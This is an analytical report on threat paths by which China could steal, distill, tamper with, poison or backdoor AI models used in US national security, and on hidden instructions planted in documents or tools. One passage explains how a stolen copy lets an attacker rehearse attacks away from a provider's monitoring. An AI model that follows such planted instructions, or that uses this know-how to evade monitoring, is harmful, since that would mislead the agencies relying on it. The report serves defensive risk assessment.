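# How China could attack or exploit the AI systems used in US national security

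## AI in US national security, and China as the adversary

The US armed forces, intelligence agencies and other agencies with a security role use artificial intelligence (AI) to summarise reports, answer questions, write code and watch networks for intruders. Since June 2026, presidential orders have required them to use more of it, faster. Private companies make most of the models. A hostile state can steal or alter a model, plant material in its training data, or hide instructions in documents it will read. It can also gather secrets that staff paste into the wrong system, collect what Americans type into its own companies' products, and use AI to speed up ordinary hacking. US agencies treat China as the most capable state in this field. The public evidence is much stronger for some of these methods than for others.

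### National security systems and their uses of AI

Federal law defines a national security system as a US government computer system used for intelligence, code-making and code-breaking, command of military forces, weapons, or anything else critical to a military or intelligence mission (44 U.S.C. 3552(b)(6)). The definition also covers systems that handle classified information, but excludes routine office business such as payroll.

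Whether a system counts as a national security system determines who sets its security rules. An interagency body, the Committee on National Security Systems, writes the rules for these systems, while ordinary federal systems come under the White House budget office and the Department of Homeland Security. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the committee 30 days to prioritise the cyber defence of national security systems. A White House fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), separately lists national security systems, systems of the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) and civilian federal systems. So a Pentagon computer is not automatically a national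 security system, and a chatbot that helps an officer draft a routine memo may well fall outside the definition, even if what the officer types would interest a foreign intelligence service.

Chatbots like these are the most ordinary use. The Pentagon opened one site, GenAI.mil, to its staff in December 2025, starting with a version of Google's Gemini. Models on classified networks are a more sensitive use. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their products on those networks, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Intelligence analysis and cyber threat detection are among the areas where officials hope AI will help most, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

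An agent is a model that a program has connected to tools, so it can open files, search databases, send messages or change records. An agent may act on a wrong answer before a person sees it, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer does harm only if a person acts on it.

### The life of a model, and where an outsider can touch it

Suppose an intelligence agency wants an assistant that helps its analysts follow foreign shipping. The model behind it goes through seven stages, and an outsider can reach all of them, though some take much more effort than others.

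1. *Training data.* A company gathers an enormous body of text, code and images, much of it from the public web. Anyone can publish a web page, so an outsider can put material into this stage without breaking into anything.
2. *Training.* The company's computers adjust billions of numbers until the model predicts that material well. To interfere here, an outsider needs a way into the company: a network intrusion, a recruited employee, or tampered software or hardware that the company relies on.
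3. *Weights.* The numbers that come out of training are the model weights. They are files, and whoever holds the files can run the model or change it. An outsider can try to copy them, or to swap in an altered set. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which makes an open-weight model. Nobody needs to steal those, but a stranger can alter a copy and offer it to others.
4. *Fine-tuning.* The agency or a contractor trains the model a little further on a smaller set of examples, say several thousand old shipping reports. The way in is through whoever writes, labels or stores the examples.
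5. *Deployment.* The model goes into service, either on the agency's own machines or as a hosted service, where it runs on the provider's servers and the analyst's text travels to them. Whoever controls those servers, or has broken into them, can read the text. If the same model is on public sale, any customer can also query it in bulk and train a copycat on the answers (distillation).
6. *Lookup of documents.* A model's training stops at some date, so the assistant searches a collection of recent reports and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. An outsider who gets a document into that collection can affect the answers. A false port notice on a website that the agency copies every night might be enough.
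7. *Use of tools.* If the assistant is an agent, it also opens attachments, queries databases and files reports. Text from an outsider now sits in the same input as the analyst's orders, and the model can mistake the one for the other.

Training runs and unpublished weights are hard to attack because they are behind a company's defences. The web pages, documents and messages that an assistant reads are much easier to attack. The agency cannot simply block all outside material, because an assistant without it would be useless for following ships.

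Security specialists classify possible harms by whether they damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, and these categories apply to AI with little change. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can see the information. It fails if a foreign service reads the analysts' questions and learns which ships the agency is watching. Integrity means that nobody has changed the system or its data without permission, and it fails if an altered model leaves one shipping company out of every summary. Availability means that the system works when people need it. It fails if the assistant goes down on the first day of a crisis.

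A loss of integrity is probably the hardest of these to notice. An outage is obvious, and the theft of large files may leave traces in network logs, but a summary that omits one company looks like any other.

### NSPM-11: faster adoption, with conditions

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the main US policy on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It replaced a Biden memorandum of October 2024, NSM-25, and has four "pillars": adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability.

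For adoption, agencies must make the most advanced commercial models broadly available to national security staff "without delay", and the military and intelligence agencies had 120 days to change their purchasing so that staff no longer lag behind the public in the AI they can use. Agencies must also buy from several vendors. Adaptation means customising commercial or open-source technology, or building something in-house, where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. The published text does not restrict which countries open-source models may come from, but it provides for a classified annex on sensitive matters, which may include such a restriction.

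Assurance is the security pillar. The memorandum defines AI security as the use of protections to ensure the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability of AI systems, from design through deployment". Those protections have to cover the whole "AI technology stack", which includes chips and data centres, data pipelines and labelling, the models, their security measures, and the applications on top. The stack matches the seven stages above fairly well and adds hardware. Document lookup and tools are not listed separately, but presumably count as part of the applications.

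The most quoted demand in this pillar is that no "commercial entity or adversary" should be able to "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies are to ensure this "through contractual clauses or other means". The wording fits a vendor better than a foreign state, because a contract can bind a company but cannot stop a foreign intelligence service. Against China, agencies have to meet the demand by defending the systems, testing them, and having a second supplier ready. The demand also covers only integrity and availability, so a spy who copies a model or reads its traffic without changing anything does not breach it. The wider definition of AI security does cover such spying.

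The emphasis on vendors follows a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon, which wanted the model for all lawful purposes, labelled the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz interpret the demand in light of that dispute, as the government's answer to who controls a system once it is in use.

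Most of the remaining duties have deadlines. The Committee on National Security Systems and the budget office had until 3 September (90 days) to issue a policy for AI in national security systems. Defence and intelligence leaders had until 3 October (120 days) to write baseline AI security practices, submit standard testing methods, and set up partnerships with willing AI companies to protect the companies' models, including from distillation. The definition of incident response covers both deliberate attacks and spillage, which is the movement of secrets onto a system not approved to hold them.

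Critics think the priorities are in the wrong order. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum gives only "lip service" to constitutional rights. EPIC's complaint is more about Americans' privacy than foreign attack, but the memorandum's timetable supports a similar objection on security grounds. It set the same 120-day deadline for faster purchasing and for the baseline security practices, and the eight agreements for classified networks came a month before the memorandum. Agencies were therefore bringing in models while the rules specific to AI were still in draft.

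Vinh Nguyen, formerly the first chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency (NSA), argues that the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards, rather than a choice between them. He says the government depends on models that it did not design and cannot replicate, so it needs its own ways to test them before use, monitor them during use, and cut them off when they go wrong. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than the White House admits, and has more doubts about the memorandum's implementation than about its text. The administration's own premise is that rivals are fielding military AI anyway and that delay carries risks.

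The reply describes the document accurately but does less to answer the worry about sequence, since Nguyen concedes that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it. However, the older security rules for classified networks stayed in force in the meantime, so the gap is limited to weaknesses specific to AI, such as planted data and hidden instructions.

### From "AI" to "super intelligence"

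NSPM-11 uses the term "artificial intelligence", but federal documents from after September 2026 often use "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead. Trump's order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), requires agencies to make this change. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the order applies to correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, but not to statutes.

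"Super intelligence" in the order refers to the same technology as "artificial intelligence", because the order takes its definition from 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), which already defined artificial intelligence and which NSPM-11 also uses. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect well beyond the best human minds, and some experts find the official usage more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*). Official usage varies. Giella found both terms on a single State Department page, and California's governor has told state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

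The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its duties include assessing adversaries' systems for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*). A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal is present. The centre's place in government may be changing. In October the administration was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information.

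### Why China

The US intelligence agencies publish a joint threat assessment every year. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence released the 2026 edition on 18 March (*DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, 2026). The assessment describes AI as a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China as "the most capable competitor", according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The agencies expect that Chinese cyber attacks would cause "significant but recoverable disruptions" to American transport if the United States intervened in a conflict over Taiwan. A commentary in The National Interest (2026) praised the assessment's treatment of the cyber threat in general but criticized it for hedging on specific operations already under way.

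Several organisations do China's hacking. Lin (2026), in *Taking a Bigger Byte*, testimony to a commission that advises Congress on China, separates them by purpose. The Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, tends towards foreign espionage and long, quiet access. The Ministry of Public Security, the national police, hacks more for control at home and pressure on critics abroad. The People's Liberation Army wants material of military use. Contractors work alongside all three. In March 2025, the US Justice Department brought charges over the company i-Soon and over hackers linked to the group known as APT27. Some of these people broke into networks on the state's orders and others on their own initiative, then sold the data or the access to more than one state customer. This makes it harder to work out who is behind an intrusion, because a contractor's break-in may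 serve a government buyer even if no government ordered it.

Lin runs Twenty Technologies, an American cyber company, so he has a commercial interest in the threat being seen as large. But his account of the two best-known campaigns is based on joint advisories from US and allied agencies.

The first, Volt Typhoon, is the American name for a group that has broken into critical infrastructure such as energy, transport and water. Its hackers hide behind hijacked routers and use the administrative tools already present on a network ("living off the land"), so defenders have little foreign software to find. US officials are worried because the hackers seem to take so little. An intruder who stays in a water utility's network for years and steals hardly anything is presumably keeping the access for later, most obviously for a crisis over Taiwan.

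Volt Typhoon has continued its campaign despite being exposed. After US authorities broke up one of its networks of hijacked devices, the group built another, according to an October report by DiMolfetta (2026), *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*. The new findings describe a three-year operation against government, defence and infrastructure networks. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the group infiltrated hundreds of infrastructure networks.

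Salt Typhoon targeted telephone and internet companies in a campaign closer to classic espionage, on a very large scale. Its hackers sought call records, which show who spoke to whom and when, and the content of selected communications. US authorities confirmed a "broad and significant" campaign in November 2024, and Canadian authorities later reported that the same hackers had probably broken into Canadian networks too.

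Federal agencies have been targets more recently. In August 2026 the FBI disabled tools that a China-linked group had used against networks at NASA, the Federal Reserve, the Senate and several departments, according to *FBI disables China-linked hacking tools used against US agencies* (DiMolfetta, 2026). On 4 December the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were "most likely responsible" for intrusions into sensitive CIA and FBI networks (quoted in Political Wire's *China Hacked Several U.S. Agencies*, 2026). That attribution is days old, and officials have hedged it.

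This record is indirect evidence of a threat to AI systems. It shows that Chinese state hackers can get into well-defended American networks and stay there, and that they want both secrets and the ability to cause disruption. That is good reason to expect them to take an interest in a model that reads intelligence reports or helps plan troop movements. But Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon broke into ordinary networks, and neither campaign shows that anyone in China has altered an American model or poisoned its data, which takes different skills.

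China denies the hacking. Its foreign ministry usually says that China opposes all cyber attacks and that Washington accuses it without proof. In 2024 a Chinese state computer-security centre called the Volt Typhoon story American disinformation. But in April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials at a closed meeting in Geneva in December 2024 had linked the infrastructure intrusions to US support for Taiwan, in remarks that the American side took as an indirect admission. The public case against China still consists largely of statements by US and allied governments and the work of private security researchers, and the intelligence behind the official statements is mostly secret.

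## What a threat path is and how one is assessed

A threat path is the sequence of steps from an adversary's first access to a harmful effect on, or through, an AI system. For example, an intruder who breaks into a government network still has to reach the model or the data it reads, interfere with it successfully, avoid discovery, and gain something from the interference. Writing out the steps lets an assessor check each one separately and see where a defence would stop the attack.

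### The four links

In the shipping assistant example, a foreign intelligence service might want the agency to lose track of one company's tankers. A path to that result has four links.

1. *Access.* The service needs a way to touch the system or something the system takes in. A false port notice on a copied website would do.
2. *A mechanism that works.* The assistant has to find the notice when an analyst asks about the company, and then give it more weight than accurate reports from elsewhere. Often it will not.
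3. *Survival of testing and monitoring.* The false answer has to get past whoever checks the system. An analyst who compares it with a satellite photograph could end the operation in a minute.
4. *An effect worth having.* The wrong answer has to change something the foreign service cares about. If the Navy is following the same tankers by radar, a false summary gains the service little.

A threat path fails if any of its links fails. Many alarming claims about AI security address only one link, the mechanism. Researchers show that they can fool a model, and news reports then assume that an attacker could get access, that the attack would survive and that it would have an effect.

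The closest official term to "threat path" is "threat scenario", from NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30, 2012). NIST defines it as a sequence of events, caused by one or more threat sources, that ends in harm. NIST recommends studying weaknesses in combination, because an attacker may be able to reach one only after exploiting another.

People often confuse a threat path with a vulnerability, a threat actor or a risk. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit. A threat actor is the person, group or state that might exploit it. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. For example, an assistant that accepts any document as true is vulnerable, and China's Ministry of State Security is a threat actor. But if the assistant reads only documents written by the agency's own staff, a false notice on a public website gives the ministry no path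 to it. Even a complete path can carry very little risk, for instance if the assistant only plans the canteen menu.

### Scoring likelihood and impact

NIST wrote SP 800-30 for ordinary federal systems, but the officials in charge of national security systems may approve it for those too. For a deliberate attack, the assessor first estimates how likely an adversary is to try, based on its capability, its intent and how closely it targets the organisation. The assessor then estimates how likely an attempt is to do harm, uses one table to combine the two estimates into an overall likelihood, and uses another to combine that likelihood with the impact into a level of risk. Every scale runs from "very low" to "very high", and the estimates apply to a stated period, such as the next year.

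The scale for intent fits the Chinese campaigns rather well. At the "high" level, an adversary keeps a presence inside the target's systems so that it can impede a core mission later, and takes great care to avoid detection. US officials describe Volt Typhoon in similar terms, although NIST wrote its description of this level about a decade before the group became publicly known.

In the tables, an event of low likelihood is a moderate risk if its impact would be very high, but a low risk if its impact would be one step lower.

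Each level also has a score from 0 to 100. NIST says an assessor assigns this score from evidence, experience and judgement, and that it is not a probability in the statistical sense. The bands are uneven, with "moderate" running from 21 to 79. In the likelihood table, moderate combined with moderate gives moderate, however many moderate steps an assessor adds. But if four steps each have a 50% chance of success, the chance that all four succeed is about 6%. NIST designed the table to combine two estimates, so for a path with four steps it is safer to multiply the probabilities.

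### A worked example

The figures in this example are pure invention. Suppose an adversary wants to slip an altered model into one agency's system within the next year. It has a 0.1 chance of getting access. If it does, the alteration has a 0.5 chance of working as intended. An alteration that works has a 0.4 chance of surviving the agency's tests and monitoring, and one that survives has a 0.5 chance of producing an effect worth having. The chance of the whole path is

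0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.01, or 1%.

Every figure after the first assumes that the earlier links succeeded, which matters because the links affect one another. For example, an alteration subtle enough to pass the tests may be too subtle to achieve much. An assessor who combines a subtle alteration's chance of passing with a crude alteration's effect will get an overall figure that is too high.

The answer is also very sensitive to the guesses. If all four chances are really half as large as guessed, the overall chance drops to about 0.06%, and if all four are twice as large, it rises to 16%. NIST cautions that risk assessments are often not precise instruments, and suggests giving ranges where the uncertainty is large. The calculation is more useful for deciding where to spend money. Halving any one of the four chances halves the overall chance, so the agency can work on whichever one is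 cheapest to reduce.

Now suppose there are ten such systems, and the adversary has a 1% chance of harming each. If those chances are independent, the chance that it harms at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. Independence is a strong assumption, because it means that success against one system makes success against another no more likely. That requires ten different models from ten suppliers, with separate staff and separate tests.

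Ten systems built on one base model do not meet that condition. If the adversary alters the model before the supplier distributes it, it needs access only once, and the alteration either works or fails for all ten systems. If the agencies still test the model separately and use it for different things, the first two links succeed or fail for all of them together, with a 0.05 chance of success (0.1 × 0.5). If those links succeed, each agency has its own 0.2 chance (0.4 × 0.5) of missing the alteration and being harmed by it. If the agencies also share their tests and uses, the attack succeeds against all ten systems or none.

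| Ten systems | At least one harmed | Three or more harmed | Average number harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten unrelated models | 9.6% | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| One base model, separate tests and uses | 4.5% | 1.6% | 0.1 |
| One base model, shared tests and uses | 1% | 1% | 0.1 |

The average is the same in every row, and sharing a model makes it less likely that anything goes wrong. But it makes several failures at once more than a hundred times as likely. For an army that would need all its systems on the first day of a war, sharing is probably worse. The table also favours the shared model by keeping the chance of access at 0.1. An adversary would presumably try harder to reach a model that gives access to ten agencies instead of one, although a single supplier might also be able to afford better defences.

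NIST makes the same point with the example of disks that fail together because an organisation bought them from one supplier at the same time. It warns that when several risks materialise at once, the total damage can exceed what the assessor expected from any one of them. NSPM-11's requirement to buy from several vendors reduces this risk, but it does not make the vendors' models fully independent, because different companies train on much of the same public web.

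### Likelihood and confidence

SP 800-30 gives an assessor a way to build an estimate. US intelligence analysts also have rules for how to word one, in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence usually known as ICD 203. An analyst who states a likelihood has to use one of these sets of terms:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
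|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence is separate from likelihood. It describes how good the basis for a judgement is, which depends on the quality and quantity of the sources, the logic, and how well the analyst understands the subject. For example, anyone can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a roughly even chance of landing heads. An analyst who knows almost nothing about a foreign election might also call it roughly even, but with low confidence. To keep readers from confusing the two, ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

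For the invented example, the assessment might read: "There is almost no chance that an adversary will harm this system with an altered model in the next year. Our confidence in this judgement is low, because we have no record of comparable attempts." Without the second sentence, a reader might take "almost no chance" for a finding, when the number behind it comes from multiplying four guesses together.

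The rules grew out of the failure of the October 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes. The estimate used confidence language without explaining it, according to a research note from the National Intelligence University. In 2004 Congress required reviewers to check how well analysts express uncertainty, and the first version of ICD 203 followed in 2007.

A practitioner who has written and edited thousands of assessments says in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, that only a tiny percentage used the framework. He finds it restrictive and cumbersome, especially for the quick emails and phone calls in which analysts do much of their best work. That is a fair complaint about daily practice, but it isn't a reason to skip separating likelihood from confidence, which takes one extra sentence. Attacks on AI raise a different problem, because many of the paths probably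 belong in the bottom two bands, and "remote" covers both a 1% chance and a 5% chance. When the possible harm is very large, that fivefold difference matters, so the assessor should give the number as well as the word.

### Catalogues of known attacks

An assessor also needs to know which mechanisms exist, and two public catalogues list them. The first is NIST's AI 100-2, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, the attacker's goals, the attacker's capabilities and access, and how much the attacker knows about the system. Each kind of attack has a number and can appear under several goals. For example, instructions hidden in a document that the model reads appear under breaches of availability, integrity and privacy.

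Hamin's draft of a new edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), published on 9 November, uses the official "SI" in place of "AI". According to NIST's announcement (2026), the draft concentrates on attacks against agents and adds a separate index for them. NIST is taking comments until 18 December.

The other catalogue is ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, compiles it from observed attacks and from realistic demonstrations by red teams, the specialists who attack a system with its owner's permission. ATLAS arranges attacks by tactic (what the attacker is trying to achieve at that point) and technique (how they try to achieve it). In September 2025 it had 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). It has grown quickly since. Cunningham and Dotter (2026)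 report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that a project with industry contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, and that MITRE now updates the catalogue every month.

ATLAS follows the order of an attack, so it can be used to map whole paths as well as single mechanisms. MITRE (2026) used it to map attacks involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and identified techniques that attackers depend on, which MITRE calls chokepoints. A defender who blocks one chokepoint breaks several paths at once.

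Neither catalogue shows how likely China is to use a technique against a particular agency. ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary hacking, comes closer because it links techniques to the groups known to use them. The October 2026 version covers 182 groups, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), including Volt Typhoon.

### Four grades of evidence

Public evidence for an attack comes in four grades.

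1. *Argued in theory.* Someone has given reasons why the attack should work, but nobody has published a test.
2. *Shown in an experiment.* Researchers or a red team have made it work.
3. *Seen in the world.* Someone has used it against a real target without permission.
4. *Attributed to China.* A government, a court filing or a security company has tied a real case to the Chinese state or to people working for it.

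MITRE rates the maturity of techniques in ATLAS on a similar scale. "Feasible" means that a technique has worked in a research setting, "demonstrated" that a red team has made it work on a realistic system, and "realized" that an attacker has used it in a real incident. The first two both count as experiments here, but an attack on a small model in a university laboratory is weaker evidence than one on a system with the defences an agency would have. The scale does not cover attribution.

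NIST SP 800-30 instead grades evidence by who has seen the attack. An attack is "confirmed" if the organisation itself has seen it, "expected" if its peers or partners have, and "possible", the lowest grade, if a somewhat credible source has described it. This scale suits an agency with its own incident records but works less well for a public assessment of China, where the main difficulty is usually establishing who was behind an incident.

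Different links of the same path can have different grades. Governments have attributed long intrusions into American networks to China, which is fourth-grade evidence for access to those networks. The evidence for the mechanism that alters a model might come only from experiments, and the useful effect might be supported only by argument. It would then be wrong to call the whole path "attributed to China", because nobody has attributed more than its first link.

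Attribution also varies in quality. An indictment that names hackers and their employers is stronger evidence than an anonymous official's remark in a newspaper. A high grade does not mean a high likelihood, and an attack that nobody has yet seen may still be likely next year if the systems it targets have only just come into use.

### Threats that leave no trace

Some attacks on AI would be hard to notice even if they succeeded. A sceptic can fairly object that this makes the threat impossible to refute, because investigators could treat both finding tampering and finding none as evidence of an attack. The Iraq estimate is a precedent for this problem too, since the 2004 Senate inquiry found that analysts had tended to treat missing evidence of weapons as a sign that Iraq was hiding them.

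An assessor can check capability, access and motive without waiting for traces of an attack. Investigators can compare the skills an attack needs with what a group has done before. They can also check whether outsiders can reach the data a system reads, and whether the harm would serve the adversary's purposes. Any of these checks can come back negative. NIST lets assessors drop a threat from consideration if they can identify no adversary with the necessary capability, and a computer with no outside connection is less exposed to attacks over a network. ODNI also expects analysts, where appropriate, to name indicators that would change their judgement, and a warning about AI that comes without any deserves suspicion.

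This reply is weaker for China than for some other adversaries. China has skilled hackers and obvious reasons to spy on the US military, so checks on capability and motive will seldom rule it out in general. An assessor has to ask whether a particular Chinese service has people who can alter a large model without spoiling it, and whether it would choose that over stealing the same secrets through the network. NIST notes that sophisticated attackers tend to take the easiest route, and change their target, timing or method when a defence gets in the way. An exotic attack on a model is therefore less likely while ordinary hacking still works, and becomes more likely as ordinary defences improve.

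A search that finds no tampering is also evidence that there was none, and the better the search, the stronger the evidence. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an assessor sees a 10% chance that someone has tampered with a collection of documents. If a search that would find 60% of all tampering, and never raises a false alarm, finds none, the chance drops to about 4%. If the search would find only 5% of tampering, the chance is still about 9.5%, and the assessor has learned almost nothing. Searches for tampering in AI models are still weak, and NIST (2026) has used a proof in the style of the logician Kurt Gödel to argue for continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems. So until someone measures how much tampering a search would catch, a sceptic and a worried official can look at the same clean result and both keep their original views.

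## Model compromise: stealing a model and altering one

Model compromise is the theft of a model or an unauthorised change to it. It covers three acts that need different skills and do different harm, though public debate tends to treat them as one.

- *Theft of weights.* Someone copies the files that make up the model. This breaches confidentiality, and the owner's copy goes on working as before.
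- *Distillation.* Someone questions the model in bulk through its normal interface and trains a copycat on the answers. This also breaches confidentiality, though in a weaker sense. The weights stay where they are, and the provider handed over every answer itself. The customer takes know-how that the provider never agreed to sell.
- *Tampering.* Someone changes the model, or replaces its files with altered ones. This breaches integrity.

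Stealing or distilling a model does not change the answers that the shipping analysts receive, but a stolen model can help a foreign service prepare an attack that changes them.

### Routes to the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), is the standard study of weight theft. It draws partly on interviews with 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies. It lists 38 ways to steal the weights, most of which involve intrusion, insiders or suppliers. Attackers have used the vast majority of the 38 against real systems of some kind.

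An intruder gets into the company's network, perhaps with a stolen password or an unpublished software flaw, and then tries to reach the machines that hold the weights. Strong defences around the main store help little if a less protected copy exists elsewhere. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, a specialist says that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own laptops.

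The intruder also has to get the files out. In 2024 RAND put the size of leading models in the terabytes. Copying two terabytes out takes about four and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, but more than 18 days if the company caps outgoing traffic from those machines at ten megabits per second. Most uses of a model require sending out only its answers, which are tiny compared with the model itself, so a company can set a low cap without much inconvenience.

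RAND's specialists disagreed about many of the routes, but they generally agreed that insiders are a serious risk. A foreign service can bribe or blackmail an employee, or get its own candidate hired. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, testimony to a House committee, Mahmood (2026) points out that about 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions took their first degrees in China. Because Chinese law requires citizens to help the intelligence services, he concludes that these researchers have "little choice but to comply". That goes too far, because the law is hard to enforce against someone living in California, although officials can put pressure on relatives at home. Most of these researchers have presumably never heard from an intelligence officer. Where someone studied is a poor guide to whether they will steal, so a company can do more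 to prevent theft by limiting what any one employee can copy than by screening employees by where they studied.

A supplier attack reaches the company through outside products or services it uses, such as open-source code, a network device or a firm with access to its data. It can be cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of the device it plugs into.

### RAND's five security levels

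RAND's specialists scored how feasible each route was for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. RAND then defined five security levels, each meant to withstand the corresponding class of attacker. A defence against a route belongs to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use that route. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, uses the same scale and restates the size of the attacker's operation for the top three levels.

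| Level | Attacker it should stop | Size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person for several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | About 10 people, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking services | About 100 people for a year, up to $10 million |
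| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000 people over several years, up to about $1 billion |

The budget rises a hundredfold between the last two levels, so a model's security depends heavily on how much China wants that model. A company with SL4 security might stop a routine operation by the Ministry of State Security but still lose its weights if Beijing made stealing them a national priority. RAND notes that even the most advanced states carry out operations at the top level infrequently.

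The levels were a proposal, and some of the detail is now out of date, but others have built on them. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from May 2026, turns the top level into requirements. It draws on existing government rules for national security systems, for rooms that hold classified material, and for shielding equipment whose stray radio signals could reveal secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the scheme from weights to the ideas behind a model, and lists 44 routes instead of 38. Ideas are harder to guard because an employee can pass one on in a short conversation. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, proposes special hardware to protect weights, and calls securing them against top-tier adversaries one of the hardest problems in AI security. Banerjee and Aarne say that defences for the top two levels need more research before companies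 can use them.

There are probably more places to protect now, too. A model that runs on an isolated classified network needs a copy of its weights there, so the Pentagon's agreements of May 2026 may have put weights in government data centres as well as company ones. Those sites have strong defences, but each copy is another target. AI tools have also made ordinary intrusion cheaper since RAND set its budgets.

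### What a thief can do with a copy

Someone who steals a model pays only to run it, not to train it. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). *AI Security Priorities* warns that a thief can also strip out the safeguards, because many of them are in the weights.

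For a system the government relies on, private practice is a more direct danger. Suppose a foreign service wants to find a piece of text that makes the shipping assistant ignore one company's tankers, and that one attempt in 10,000 works. On a hosted service, the provider can log every attempt. If each has a 0.1% chance of raising an alarm, the chance of making 10,000 attempts without one is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. With a stolen copy, the service can make all its attempts on its own machines, where nobody else is watching, and use only the text that worked. (All these figures are invented.)

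Having the weights also makes it easier to search for text that leads the model to a wrong answer. Someone with the weights can calculate how each small change to the text would push the model towards that answer, then pursue the most promising changes. The service may therefore need far fewer attempts than if it saw only the model's answers and had to guess which changes might help.

This advantage has limits. The thief may not have the agency's fine-tuning, its private instructions to the model, its document collection or its filters, so an attack that works on the stolen model alone may fail against the whole system. The agency may also replace the model within months. If the agency uses an open-weight model, any foreign intelligence service can practise on it without stealing anything. NSPM-11 allows such models, so agencies that choose one should assume that adversaries know how it behaves.

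### What China has stolen, on the public record

In the clearest case, a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. In 2022 and 2023 he took more than two thousand pages of Google's AI-related documents, including some on how its AI data centres work. Mahmood says an encounter with Chinese intelligence officers prompted the thefts. The documents could help China build its own models, but they did not include a finished model.

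Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, also says insiders believe states regularly steal the weights of leading models, citing a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI. This may be true, but the claim is second-hand, and no government has published a case that confirms it. Chinese hackers have certainly shown interest in AI companies. Mahmood cites OpenAI's disclosure in October 2024 that a Chinese espionage group had sent its employees carefully personalised deceptive emails. In July 2026 former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept up with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

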